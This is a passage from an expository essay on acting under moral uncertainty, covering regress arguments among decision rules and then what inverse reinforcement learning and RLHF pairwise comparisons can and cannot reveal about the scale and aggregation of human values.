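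Suppose that $m$ is less than $M$. By the Analog Principle, the agent applies the same procedure at every order. Its candidate values come arbitrarily close to some fixed list of values, whose lowest and highest entries for this option are $m$ and $M$. By the Dominance Principle, applying the procedure to that list would raise the lowest entry above $m$. By continuity, applying it to a list that is close enough must also raise the lowest entry above $m$. But no $m_k$ is greater than $m$, so $m$ and $M$ must be equal.

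Without the Analog Principle, the rules could narrow the range by a smaller fraction at each higher order. If they removed half of the range at order 1, a quarter of what was left at order 2, an eighth at order 3, and so on, about 29% of the original range would remain after all finite orders.

Trammell's second theorem deals with such cases by continuing past the finite orders. The *ordinals* extend the counting numbers. After 1, 2, 3 and all the rest comes $\omega$, then $\omega+1$, and so on without end. If a range remains after every finite order, people can still disagree about where in it the answer should be. A proposal to take the midpoint, for instance, is a rule of order $\omega$, and someone who doubts it needs a rule of order $\omega+1$.

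By Theorem 2, subjective choiceworthiness is well-defined if the agent accepts the Dominance Principle and has credence in only finitely many rules at each ordinal, all of them complete. Continuity and the Analog Principle are no longer needed. As long as the range contains more than one point, the Dominance Principle shrinks it again at some later order. The lower end can't keep rising forever, because each rise passes over a different fraction and there are only countably many fractions, while the ordinals extend beyond any countable series. The shrinking must therefore stop, which can happen only when the range is a single point.

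### Rules that don't compromise

Both theorems rely mainly on the Dominance Principle, which many familiar rules violate. Trammell calls a rule *compromising* if it satisfies the principle and *stubborn* if it doesn't. A rule that values an option at its worst possible result is stubborn, because it puts the value at the bottom of the range. My Favourite Theory is stubborn too, as Tarsney points out.

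Even a little credence in the worst-case rule can determine the answer. In Trammell's example, an agent has 99% credence in the expected-value rule and 1% in the worst-case rule, at every order. One option has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0. The other is certain to be worth 0.0001. By the expected-value rule, the first option is worth 0.99 at order 1, $0.99^2$ at order 2 and $0.99^k$ at order $k$, because each new average includes a 1% chance that the value is 0. From order 917 on, it is worth less than 0.0001. In the limit it is worth nothing, so by this reasoning the agent should choose the second option, even though the first is obviously better.

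The same thing happens in the health budget if we take the numbers in the table at face value. With 1% credence in the worst-case rule at every order, C starts with an expected value of 9.5 and B with 6.1. As the order increases, both fall toward their worst values, which are 0 for C and 2 for B. From order 100 on, even the expected-value rule ranks B above C.

If the agent also gives some credence to a best-case rule at every order, the range never shrinks, because the worst-case rule fixes its lower end and the best-case rule fixes its upper end.

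Trammell is somewhat reassured that compromise can spread too. The range still shrinks to a point if the agent has credence only in compromising rules at some orders, and such orders keep recurring all the way up the transfinite hierarchy. But it's hard to see why someone who takes the worst-case rule seriously at most orders would dismiss it completely at others, and the Analog Principle would forbid doing so.

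So the theorems require certainty about a general principle that many rules satisfy, which is a weaker requirement than certainty about one rule. But an agent that is even slightly unsure of the Dominance Principle may have credence in stubborn rules, and convergence can then fail or give an absurd answer. Trammell acknowledges that people may rarely or never be certain of the principle. Tarsney adds that an ideal agent should probably have some credence in infinitely many rules, with no limit on the values they assign, which can prevent convergence even if every rule is compromising.

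### The common scale is an assumption

MacAskill constructed a case in which the answer flips forever between two options, $x$ and $y$. The agent has a credence of 18/23 in the expected-value rule and 5/23 in a square-root rule, and it has the same two credences in the two states of the world. To apply the square-root rule, the agent measures how far an option is above the worst option in each state, takes the square root, and averages the results.

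| | Credence 18/23 | Credence 5/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0: the two states | $x=0,\ y=1$ | $x=4,\ y=0$ |
| Order 1: expected-value rule, square-root rule | $x=20/23,\ y=18/23$ | $x=10/23,\ y=18/23$ |
| Order 1 after rescaling | $x=1,\ y=0$ | $x=0,\ y=4$ |

The last row comes from subtracting a constant from each column and then multiplying both columns by 23/2. On MacAskill's reading, these changes are harmless because they preserve the relative sizes of all the differences. But $x$ and $y$ have exactly traded places. If the agent rescales after every step, they trade places again at order 2, and the process never converges.

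Trammell replies that the agent can't rescale one order without rescaling the others. If the agent learned that the expected-value rule was correct, but not which state it was in, the subjective choiceworthiness of $x$ would be 20/23. If it learned that it was in the second state, the subjective choiceworthiness of $x$ would be 4. Both numbers measure the same quantity, so any change of scale must apply to both.

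Trammell also considers the square-root rule incoherent as stated, because its results depend on the choice of unit. With the original numbers, $x$ is worth half as much under the square-root rule as under the expected-value rule. If we divide all the values by four, $x$ is worth 5/23 under both rules. Trammell therefore allows only rules whose results don't depend on an arbitrary choice of unit or zero point. The cautious rule from the earlier example qualifies, and so does Lara Buchak's theory of rational risk aversion.

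This answers MacAskill's case, but only because Trammell's framework puts every value at every order on one scale by definition, which makes their units and levels comparable. The framework starts from a single cardinal quantity, subjective choiceworthiness, and defines all the other values as what that quantity would be if the agent knew more.

Trammell gives some reasons to think that the quantity is cardinal. The difference between seeing a good doctor and seeing one who is very slightly worse seems smaller than the difference between seeing the slightly worse doctor and seeing none. Trammell also suggests that if the regress must have some solution, cardinality is more plausible because it provides one. But even if these reasons are good, an agent still needs a way to put T1, T2 and T3 on the scale. Trammell applies the theorems to moral uncertainty only when the agent has finitely many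 complete, cardinal moral theories and already knows how to compare them.

In the health budget example, a little credence in the worst-case rule made B win because B's worst value is 2 and C's is 0. Adding 10 to every number in T1's row leaves T1 the same value function, but it raises C's worst value to 10 while B's stays at 2. C then wins at every order and in the limit.

The theorems also don't settle how to combine doubts about facts with doubts about values. The different forms of expected value agree under certain conditions, but other rules can give conflicting answers depending on whether the agent combines these doubts in one step or two. One such rule values an option at its second-lowest possible value. With three moral theories and three states of the world, there are nine combinations. One option is worth 3 in all nine. The other is worth 4 in seven of them, 1 in another and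 2 in the last, where the 1 and the 2 involve different theories and different states. If the agent applies the rule to all nine values at once, the second option is worth 2 and loses. The second option is worth 4 and wins if the agent applies the rule to the states within each theory, and then to the three results.

### Running out of doubts

People do manage to act, and hardly anyone feels trapped in a regress. In The Philosophers' Magazine in 2014, Sepielli explained this by distinguishing conscious uncertainty from uncertainty we don't think about. A guitarist wouldn't bet their life on what the guitar's strings are, but doesn't consciously wonder about it while playing, as they would with an unfamiliar banjo. Sepielli suggests that we need rules only for conscious uncertainty, which usually runs out after a step or two of the regress.

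Sepielli doesn't think this fully solves the problem. Suppose a doctor isn't sure whether a medicine is safe for a child. She drinks some coffee, feels a rush of confidence and writes the prescription. This is no less reckless than writing it while still in doubt. On Sepielli's view, thinking about higher-order rules only postpones recklessness, although postponing it has some value. An agent that has considered several rules can give weight to each, instead of acting on one as though there were no alternatives.

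Tarsney finds it plausible that people, who have limited time to think, can never fully satisfy the demands of rationality. This is less plausible for agents with unlimited reasoning ability, which are the kind the regress argument is about.

### One unconditional norm

Tarsney accepts externalism but applies it to only one norm, the *enkratic principle*. In its simplest form, the principle requires an agent to do whatever it is certain it has most reason to do. Tarsney extends it to uncertain agents by requiring them to maximize expected choiceworthiness, whether or not they believe this is the right rule. Tarsney calls this a second-order norm, counting moral theories as first-order. The agent's doubts about morality still affect what it should do, but its doubts about the rule don't, so the regress stops there.

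Tarsney treats these doubts differently because he thinks being rational means responding appropriately to one's beliefs about *objective reasons*, the considerations that count for or against an option. Moral beliefs are about such reasons. The belief that an option is rationally required is not about such reasons, because a person can think an option is irrational without thinking that anything else counts against it. On this view, an agent that is 90% sure that My Favourite Theory is correct should still choose C, given the numbers in the health budget table.

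This view handles Podgorski's case well. The risky option is certain to be worth 1 and the safe one 0, so the risky option has the higher expected choiceworthiness.

Tarsney also gives an argument against internalism that doesn't involve a regress. Suppose that no requirement of rationality applies to people whose credence in it is below 50%. Someone who is 47% sure that she is required to do something could then conclude, with certainty, that she isn't. If beliefs about rationality made themselves true in this way, it would be unclear what they were about. The argument resembles Weatherson's point that every theorist has to be an externalist to some degree.

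Neither argument shows that the unconditional norm has to be expected choiceworthiness. Tarsney uses it as a simple example, and points out that a rule that allowed more risk aversion or ignored tiny probabilities would stop the regress equally well. Tarsney prefers a rule based on *stochastic dominance*, which forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. An agent unsure which of these rules to use would still not know which one applies unconditionally.

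Like Trammell, Tarsney needs a common scale, and he adopts the one that MacAskill proposed for all theories. He treats doubts about how two theories compare as uncertainty among amplified versions of them.

The boundary between beliefs about reasons and beliefs about rationality can also be hard to draw, especially for caution. Suppose the alternative to the unreliable treatment, which has an even chance of being worth 4 or 0, is certain to be worth 1.5. If the agent's value functions are themselves risk-averse, as in Dietrich and Jabarian's example, they give the treatment a value of 1, so the agent should choose the alternative. If its value functions are risk-neutral and it merely believes that a cautious rule is correct, that belief has no effect under Tarsney's norm. The treatment is then worth 2, so the agent should choose it. Trammell avoids this difficulty by excluding moral theories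 that include claims about how to respond to uncertainty.

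## How much of a value scale behavior can reveal

Most of these rules start from a table of value functions, and many need its rows to share a unit. An agent that learns its values has to infer the rows from evidence, much of it human behavior. Behavior can reveal a lot about each row separately but much less about how to convert between their units, so designers can't rely on it to avoid the philosophical dispute about how theories compare.

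### Working backward from actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. In the usual setup, a Markov decision process, a person moves between *states* by taking *actions*. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a next state $s'$, which may depend on chance, and brings a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts $\gamma^t$ as much, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

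The method also needs a *behavioral model*, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their policy. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. An observer who assumes that Ben knows what is in the can will conclude that he wants anchovies, even if he wants tuna.

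The simplest behavioral model says that people always act optimally. A more forgiving one, *Boltzmann rationality*, allows for mistakes and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}} .$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks better actions. At $\beta=0$ all choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes close to acting optimally.

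Suppose an official who holds T1 chooses once among the three health budgets. There are no later steps, so the values of $Q^*$ are T1's row: 10, 8 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the official has an 88% chance of choosing A, a 12% chance of choosing B, and about a 1 in 25,000 chance of choosing C.

### Reward functions that fit the same data

Several reward functions may explain a person's behavior equally well, however much of it we observe. *Identifiability* is the extent to which data of a given kind could determine a reward function, even if there were unlimited amounts of it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise by treating a data source as a function $f$ from reward functions to data. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, nothing from that source can tell $R_1$ and $R_2$ apart. This may not matter.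 If $g(R)$ is what the designers want to compute from the reward function, such as its best policy, the ambiguity is harmless as long as

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

Whether data identify a reward function well enough depends on how the designers will use it. They can find the best policy for one person even when the reward function is quite ambiguous, but adding up several people's reward functions requires less ambiguity.

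The results use four ways of changing a reward function:

- *Potential shaping* adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ gives every state a number. Suppose that a hiker can reach a hut by the ridge, with rewards of 0 and then 10, or by the valley, with rewards of 3 and then 5. With $\gamma=0.9$, the ridge is worth $0+0.9\times10=9$ and the valley $3+0.9\times5=7.5$. If $\Phi$ is 10 on the ridge and 0 everywhere else, the ridge's rewards become 9 and then 0. The ridge is still worth 9, but the reward comes earlier.
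- *Redistribution across successor states* changes the rewards for an action's possible results without changing their average. If a treatment works half the time, rewards of 4 for success and 0 for failure have the same average as 2 and 2, or as 10 and −6.
- *Positive scaling* multiplies all the rewards by one positive number, as when T3's row goes from 0, 2, 30 to 0, 0.2, 3.
- An *optimality-preserving transformation* allows any change that keeps the same actions optimal. Formally, one picks a new value $\psi(s)$ for each state, and then any new rewards $R'$ for which the expected value of $R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\psi(s')$ equals $\psi(s)$ if $a$ was optimal before and is smaller if it wasn't. In a single choice, 10, 8, 0 could become 10, 1, 0 or even 3, −500, 2.

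### What each kind of behavior determines

Optimal behavior reveals the least. Skalse and colleagues prove that it determines a reward function only up to transformations that preserve which actions are optimal. Even this result assumes that the person sometimes takes each optimal action, because otherwise an observer can't distinguish a tie from a preference. An official who holds T1 and never makes mistakes always chooses A, so an observer can't tell whether B is a close second or a disaster. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also shows that in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some reward functions share all their optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

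Boltzmann behavior reveals much more if the observer knows $\beta$. It determines the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution. In a single choice we can see why by taking the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities:

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\beta\,\big(R(A)-R(B)\big).$$

The error-prone official's choice rates therefore give a gap of 2 between A and B and a gap of 8 between B and C, which is everything in T1's row except its zero point. This information comes from the official's mistakes. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons between courses of action reveal more than perfect ones, but they stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, someone who picked the worse of two options 12% of the time, however large the gap, would reveal only which one they preferred.

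Choices between lotteries over *trajectories*, which are complete sequences of states and actions, also give information about gaps. If a person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected total reward, their choices determine the reward function up to positive scaling and a restricted kind of potential shaping, in which $\Phi$ is the same at every starting state. These changes apply a positive affine transformation to the total rewards, as in the example of the traveler choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam.

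| Unlimited data on | What can still vary | In a single choice, the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behavior | Optimality-preserving transformations | Which options are best |
| Boltzmann behavior, $\beta$ known | Shaping and redistribution | Every gap, in units set by $\beta$ |
| Boltzmann behavior, $\beta$ unknown | Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling | The ratios between gaps |
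| Preferences over lotteries of trajectories | Restricted shaping and positive scaling | The ratios between gaps |

(Rewards for events that can't happen are also free to vary in every row.)

### The noise level as a hidden unit

Only the second row of the table leaves no freedom in the scale, and it does so by assuming a value for $\beta$. For a choice between two options, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

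$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R(x)-R(y))}} ,$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model that researchers also fit to human ratings. A gap of 2 with $\beta=1$ gives $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. So does a gap of 1 with $\beta=2$, and so does a gap of 20 with $\beta=0.1$. The official's choices are equally compatible with strong views and frequent lapses, or with weak views and careful attention.

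The same holds for longer sequences of choices, because multiplying all the rewards by $c$ multiplies $Q^*$ by $c$, and dividing $\beta$ by $c$ cancels the change. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this ambiguity for players in competitive games, and warns that a wrong assumption about the noise biases the scale of the learned rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) selects, from all the reward functions that fit a person's behavior, the logarithm of their choice probabilities. One unit of this reward means only that the odds of choosing an option are multiplied by $e$, or about 2.7.

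A short argument by Skalse and Abate suggests that a better model of human error wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose that a person's choice probabilities vary continuously with their reward function, and that multiplying the rewards by a positive number never changes these probabilities. We can then shrink any reward function toward zero without affecting the person's behavior. Since all reward functions shrink to the same limit, they must all produce the same behavior, and watching the person would reveal nothing about their rewards. In any useful continuous model, the choices must therefore depend on the size of the rewards, and the learned size then depends on the model's assumptions about noise.

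Skalse and Abate show that when an observer learns a single reward function, assuming the wrong noise level $\beta$ only rescales that function, so it still ranks all policies correctly. If the goal is a correct ranking, the Boltzmann model is robust only to this kind of error.

Their distance measure for reward functions also ignores scale. It first removes differences due to shaping and redistribution, then divides each function by its overall size. The distance is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies the same way. T3's original row and the same row divided by ten are therefore at distance zero, even though replacing one with the other switches the agent's choice between C and B. A method can recover each reward function perfectly by this standard and still not recover the scale that determines the agent's choice.

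### Adding rewards learned from different people

Suppose that an observer watches several people, whose true reward functions $R_i$ are on a correct common scale, and assumes the same $\hat\beta$ for all of them. If person $i$'s true inverse temperature is $\beta_i$, the observer learns $(\beta_i/\hat\beta)R_i$, apart from shaping and redistribution. The credence-weighted sum is then

$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{\beta_i}{\hat\beta}\,R_i=\frac1{\hat\beta}\sum_i (p_i\beta_i)\,R_i .$$

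The effective weight on each function is $p_i\beta_i$ instead of $p_i$, so people who choose more consistently get more weight.

Suppose three officials hold T1, T2 and T3, the numbers in the original health budget are correct, and the observer assumes $\beta=1$ for everybody. This is accurate for the first two officials, but the one who holds T3 is overworked and has a $\beta$ of 0.3. The observer therefore infers values of 0, 0.6 and 9 for T3 instead of 0, 2 and 30. B then scores 5.82 and C scores 5.3, so the agent chooses B. If the third official had been rested enough to have a $\beta$ of 1, the agent would have chosen C.

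Shaping and redistribution don't affect this calculation. Shaping lowers a function's total by the same amount for every policy (the expected value of $\Phi$ at the start), and redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected reward. But they can matter for other rules. Maximin compares levels across functions, and shaping can change those levels. A rule that is cautious about outcomes would treat a sure 2 differently from an even chance of 4 or 0, and we can't tell from Boltzmann choices which of these a treatment offers.

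One could stipulate that equal choice rates mean equal stakes. This would be another kind of normalization, like equal range or equal variance, but it would oddly give a moral view less weight when the person who holds it is distracted. Money seems a better anchor, since each person's choices can reveal how much they would pay for an improvement. If a traveler's learned reward falls by 2 for each hour of travel and by 0.1 for each pound spent, an hour is worth £20 to them, and doubling both numbers doesn't change that. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, cautions that even this requires that no unobserved influence on the choice varies with time or cost. Adding two travelers' values in pounds also assumes that a pound matters equally to both, and their choices of route don't reveal whether it does.

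Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, conclude that methods for combining people's reward functions should ignore scale, so they adapt voting rules instead. A Borda count over all policies would be impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. They therefore represent each policy as a point that records how often it leads to each state and action. A policy's score for one person is the fraction of the space's volume occupied by policies that person likes less. Volume is used here as option sizes are in MacAskill's version of the Borda Rule, and it isn't clear in either case why that measure is the right one.

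Designers who keep the numbers have to choose how to combine them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates the statistical task of learning each party's preferences from the normative task of combining them, and describes equal weighting as "a modeling and normative choice." One objective it considers is a policy's value to the worst-off party. This is a form of maximin, so it needs levels of value that choice data can't supply.

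### Candidates that describe one person

The position is much better when all the candidates are hypotheses about the same person. Suppose that an agent has watched the official choose A over B 88% of the time and wants to know how the official would value a new option, D. It has two candidate reward functions:

| Candidate | Credence | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
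| Second | 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| Average | | 10 | 8 | 8.4 |

The agent prefers A to D. The official's behavior puts both candidates on the same scale, so the second row can't be doubled arbitrarily. With $\beta=1$, the doubled row would predict that the official chooses A over B 98% of the time, which is false. The agent doesn't need the correct $\beta$, as long as it uses the same one for both candidates, because a wrong value multiplies both rows by the same number.

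The problem returns if the agent is also unsure about the noise level and lets it differ between candidates. The doubled row, 20, 16 and 30, fits the data perfectly with $\beta=0.5$. The averages are then 14 for A and 14.4 for D, so the agent switches to D without learning anything. To prevent this, designers can require the gap between A and B to be the same on every candidate. This is Sepielli's method of comparing theories by the verdicts they share. It works better here than it did for utilitarians and prioritarians because both candidates have to fit all the official's observed choices. They therefore agree on the ratios of all the gaps those choices reveal, and it doesn't matter which of those gaps the designers use.

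*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on personalizing models to individual users, uses a different anchor. It represents a user's reward function as a weighted sum of components, with weights that must add up to 1. For example, if one user's choices give coefficients of 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If another user's choices give 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are the same, and the method attributes the whole difference to noise in the second user's choices. That works well for serving each user separately. But anyone who added the two users' rewards together would be assuming, because of this convention, that both users care equally strongly.

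A single evaluator isn't quite enough, because a person may be more consistent about some things than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says that standard methods for learning rewards from human feedback treat $\beta$ as fixed, and proposes changing it to allow for cognitive bias. If someone answers questions about money carefully and questions about animals in a hurry, a single $\beta$ will make animals appear to matter less to them than they do.

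Candidates can also describe the same person under different behavioral models. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) discusses someone who is thinking of joining a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward that is $t$ steps away by $1+t$. At the start, joining and exercising is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$, more than the 0 for going home. After joining, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so the person would rather go home.

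Someone who doesn't foresee this change of mind will buy the membership and never use it. An observer who assumes ordinary discounting must conclude that the purchase itself was worth something, though its true reward is −1. The two models' candidates may not agree on any gap that could set a common scale. Skalse and Abate also prove that when people don't discount exponentially, it can be impossible to identify even the correct optimal policy from their behavior.

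In practice, data are limited, so two training runs with different settings can learn very different reward gaps from the same choices. On T3's original numbers, an official with $\beta=1$ would choose B over C only about once in 1.4 trillion times. If the official chooses C in all of 1,000 trials, a larger gap between the two rewards always fits the data slightly better, so there is no best estimate. The learned gap then depends on when training stops or how heavily it penalizes large rewards.

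### Learning several values at once

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) split the task of learning a person's values into two steps. They first learn a *grounding* for each value, such as safety or fairness. A grounding is a reward function that measures how well a course of action serves the value. They then use an individual's behavior to learn how much weight that person puts on each value.

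They illustrate the framework with a driver who has two possible routes:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City center | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, even though efficiency has twice the weight and the city route is more efficient. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units of measurement. "Efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability" therefore has meaning only once we have chosen the units. If we express fuel use in a unit twice as large, the sustainability scores become −1.0 and −0.6. The same weights then give −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the highway, so the driver should take the city route.

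They prove that a learned grounding is good enough for every possible set of weights if it differs from the true one only by a constant for each value and one multiplier that all the values share. A credence-weighted sum makes sense under this same condition. To meet it, they use comparisons that measure how much better one course of action is than another. They convert the true gap into a number between 0 and 1 using the Bradley-Terry formula with a fixed noise level, but interpret the result as a strength of preference rather than a probability. A score of 0.88 then means a gap of 2 for every value.

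The method worked well in two simulations, one of firefighters who weigh professionalism against saving as many lives as possible and one of drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. The learned groundings matched the true preferences in over 98% of comparisons for the firefighters and in all comparisons for the drivers. For the firefighters, the learned weights were also almost exact, such as 0.401 and 0.601 where the true weights were 0.4 and 0.6.

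The simulation computed the comparison scores from true rewards that already had a common scale for different values, so these results don't show that people's judgments contain one. The design also kept the learned rewards in similar ranges. For human evaluators, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking for ratings and applying the same formula to them. One rating point would then count the same for every value, so evaluators who used the whole scale for sustainability but only the middle of it for comfort would unknowingly set an exchange rate between the two.

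Comparisons between people rest on two further assumptions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone understands the values in roughly the same way. They acknowledge that this isn't always true, since fairness can mean equal workloads to one person and balanced give and take to another. They also assume that each person's weights add up to 1, as in *The Missing Coefficients*, so somebody who cares intensely about everything looks the same as somebody who barely cares about anything.

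Weights can be ambiguous even when the units are fixed. One simulated driver put no weight on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, but the method learned weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, respectively. The learned weights still led to the same routes. Roads with shorter travel times also tend to use less fuel, so moving some weight from efficiency to sustainability didn't change the driver's choices.

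### Using the learned values somewhere else

In a city where saving time no longer saved fuel, those two sets of weights could favor different routes. The learned weights might give a lower score to a slightly faster route that used much more fuel, but the driver, who doesn't care about fuel, would take it.

Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that this is a general problem. Suppose a treatment works half the time and the alternative is worth a sure 1.5. Rewards of 4 for success and 0 for failure lead to the same choice as rewards of 2 for either outcome, since both average 2. If the treatment's success rate falls to 30%, its expected reward is 1.2 with the first pair and 2 with the second, so the alternative is now better under the first pair, while the treatment is still better under the second. Changing the discount rate has a similar effect on the hiker. With $\gamma=0.5$, the valley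 is worth 5.5 and the ridge 5 on the original rewards, but the ridge is still worth 9 on the shaped rewards.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight difference between the old and new environments removes all guarantees. For any behavior observed in the old environment, there are two reward functions that both fit it but are as far apart as possible in the new one, or arbitrarily close to that. The result for changed success rates depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, but the problem with discounting remains.

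Observing behavior in more varied environments can reveal more of a value scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that behavior in two sufficiently different environments identifies a person's rewards up to a constant. But the proof assumes the noise level is known, and that assumption still sets the unit. If we watched the official who holds T1 working in many countries, we could determine T1's row almost completely, but the exchange rate between T1 and T3 would be as uncertain as before.

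## What pairwise human judgments reveal about strength of preference

Companies that train language models rarely track one person's choices for long. They show many people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and pool the replies. When one person chooses A over B 88% of the time, the rate reveals something about how strongly that person prefers A. But the same rate in a pool of anonymous raters could arise because they all mildly prefer A and sometimes choose B by mistake, or because 88% of them prefer A and the rest prefer B, by any amount.

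### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually has two stages. The developer first trains a *reward model*, a neural network that scores responses, to predict which responses raters will choose. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from its original behavior. A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons but makes the same assumption about how scores produce choices.

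That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option form of Boltzmann rationality, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Here a single set of scores $r$ has to serve for all raters:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing

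$$\sum \log\!\Big(1+e^{-(r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser}))}\Big)$$

over all the comparisons. With only two responses, the best scores reproduce the win rate exactly, so a response that wins a share $p$ of the comparisons leads by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Winning 60% gives a lead of 0.41, and winning 99% a lead of 4.6. With more responses, no set of scores may match every win rate, and the fit is a compromise.

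The sizes of these leads matter in the second stage. Ideally, the tuned model produces response $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. With $\lambda=0.1$, a lead of 0.41 multiplies the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by about 58.

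### When raters disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is who the rater is.

Suppose we know that, on a utility scale common to all raters, 60% prefer X to Y by 1 unit and 40% prefer Y to X by 10 units. Mean utility favors Y, because X's average advantage over Y is $0.6\times1-0.4\times10=-3.4$. But if raters never make mistakes, X wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score.

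Raters' mistakes improve the result because they reveal how strongly people hold their preferences. If every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same inverse temperature $\beta$, people who slightly prefer X will sometimes choose Y, while people who strongly prefer Y will rarely choose X.

| Raters' consistency | X's share of wins | Fitted scores favor |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 60% | X by 0.41 |
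| $\beta=2$ | 52.8% | X by 0.11 |
| $\beta=1$ | 43.9% | Y by 0.25 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 42.3% | Y by 0.31 |

The order reverses when $\beta$ falls below about 1.6. At $\beta=0.1$, dividing the fitted gap by $\beta$ gives 3.1, close to the true 3.4. We could therefore estimate the mean closely from the choices of enough very erratic raters, but not from those of careful raters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two responses, the fitted scores rank them by *Borda count*, which here means a response's average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

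Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change to the score of response $y$ can't improve the fit any further, which requires

$$\underset{z}{\text{average}}\ \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\underset{z}{\text{average}}\ P(y\text{ over }z).$$

The right side is $y$'s Borda count. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count always has a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. The older work assumed a single set of scores had produced the choices, but Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to raters who want different things.

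Suppose 45% of a large group of officials hold T1, 35% hold T2 and 20% hold T3, and they compare the three health budgets without mistakes. The average win rates are 0.55 for C, 0.50 for B and 0.45 for A, which gives fitted scores of about 0.13, 0 and −0.13. These scores put the budgets in the same order as the Borda Rule did when applied to the theories' rankings.

(Theories can't vote strategically, but officials can. If everyone who holds T1 pretended to prefer B to A, B's average win rate would rise to 0.725 and B would come first. They would prefer that to C.)

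Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. In effect, pairwise learning replaces each rater's utilities with percentiles, so it underweights extreme likes and dislikes. This protects the majority from a few people with extreme views, much as normalization protects an agent from a fanatical theory, but it can also do harm. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises high school students about college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention it less, which badly hurts the minority who need it.

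The scores rank responses in the same order as their mean utilities if hidden context adds random noise that is independent for each response and has the same distribution for all of them. That might fairly describe lapses in attention, but it doesn't describe disagreement about values. In general, no algorithm can recover the order of mean utilities from mistake-free comparisons. If the strengths in the first example are swapped, so that 60% prefer X by 10 units and 40% prefer Y by 1, the mean favors X by 5.6. The comparisons stay the same, so no algorithm can get both cases right.

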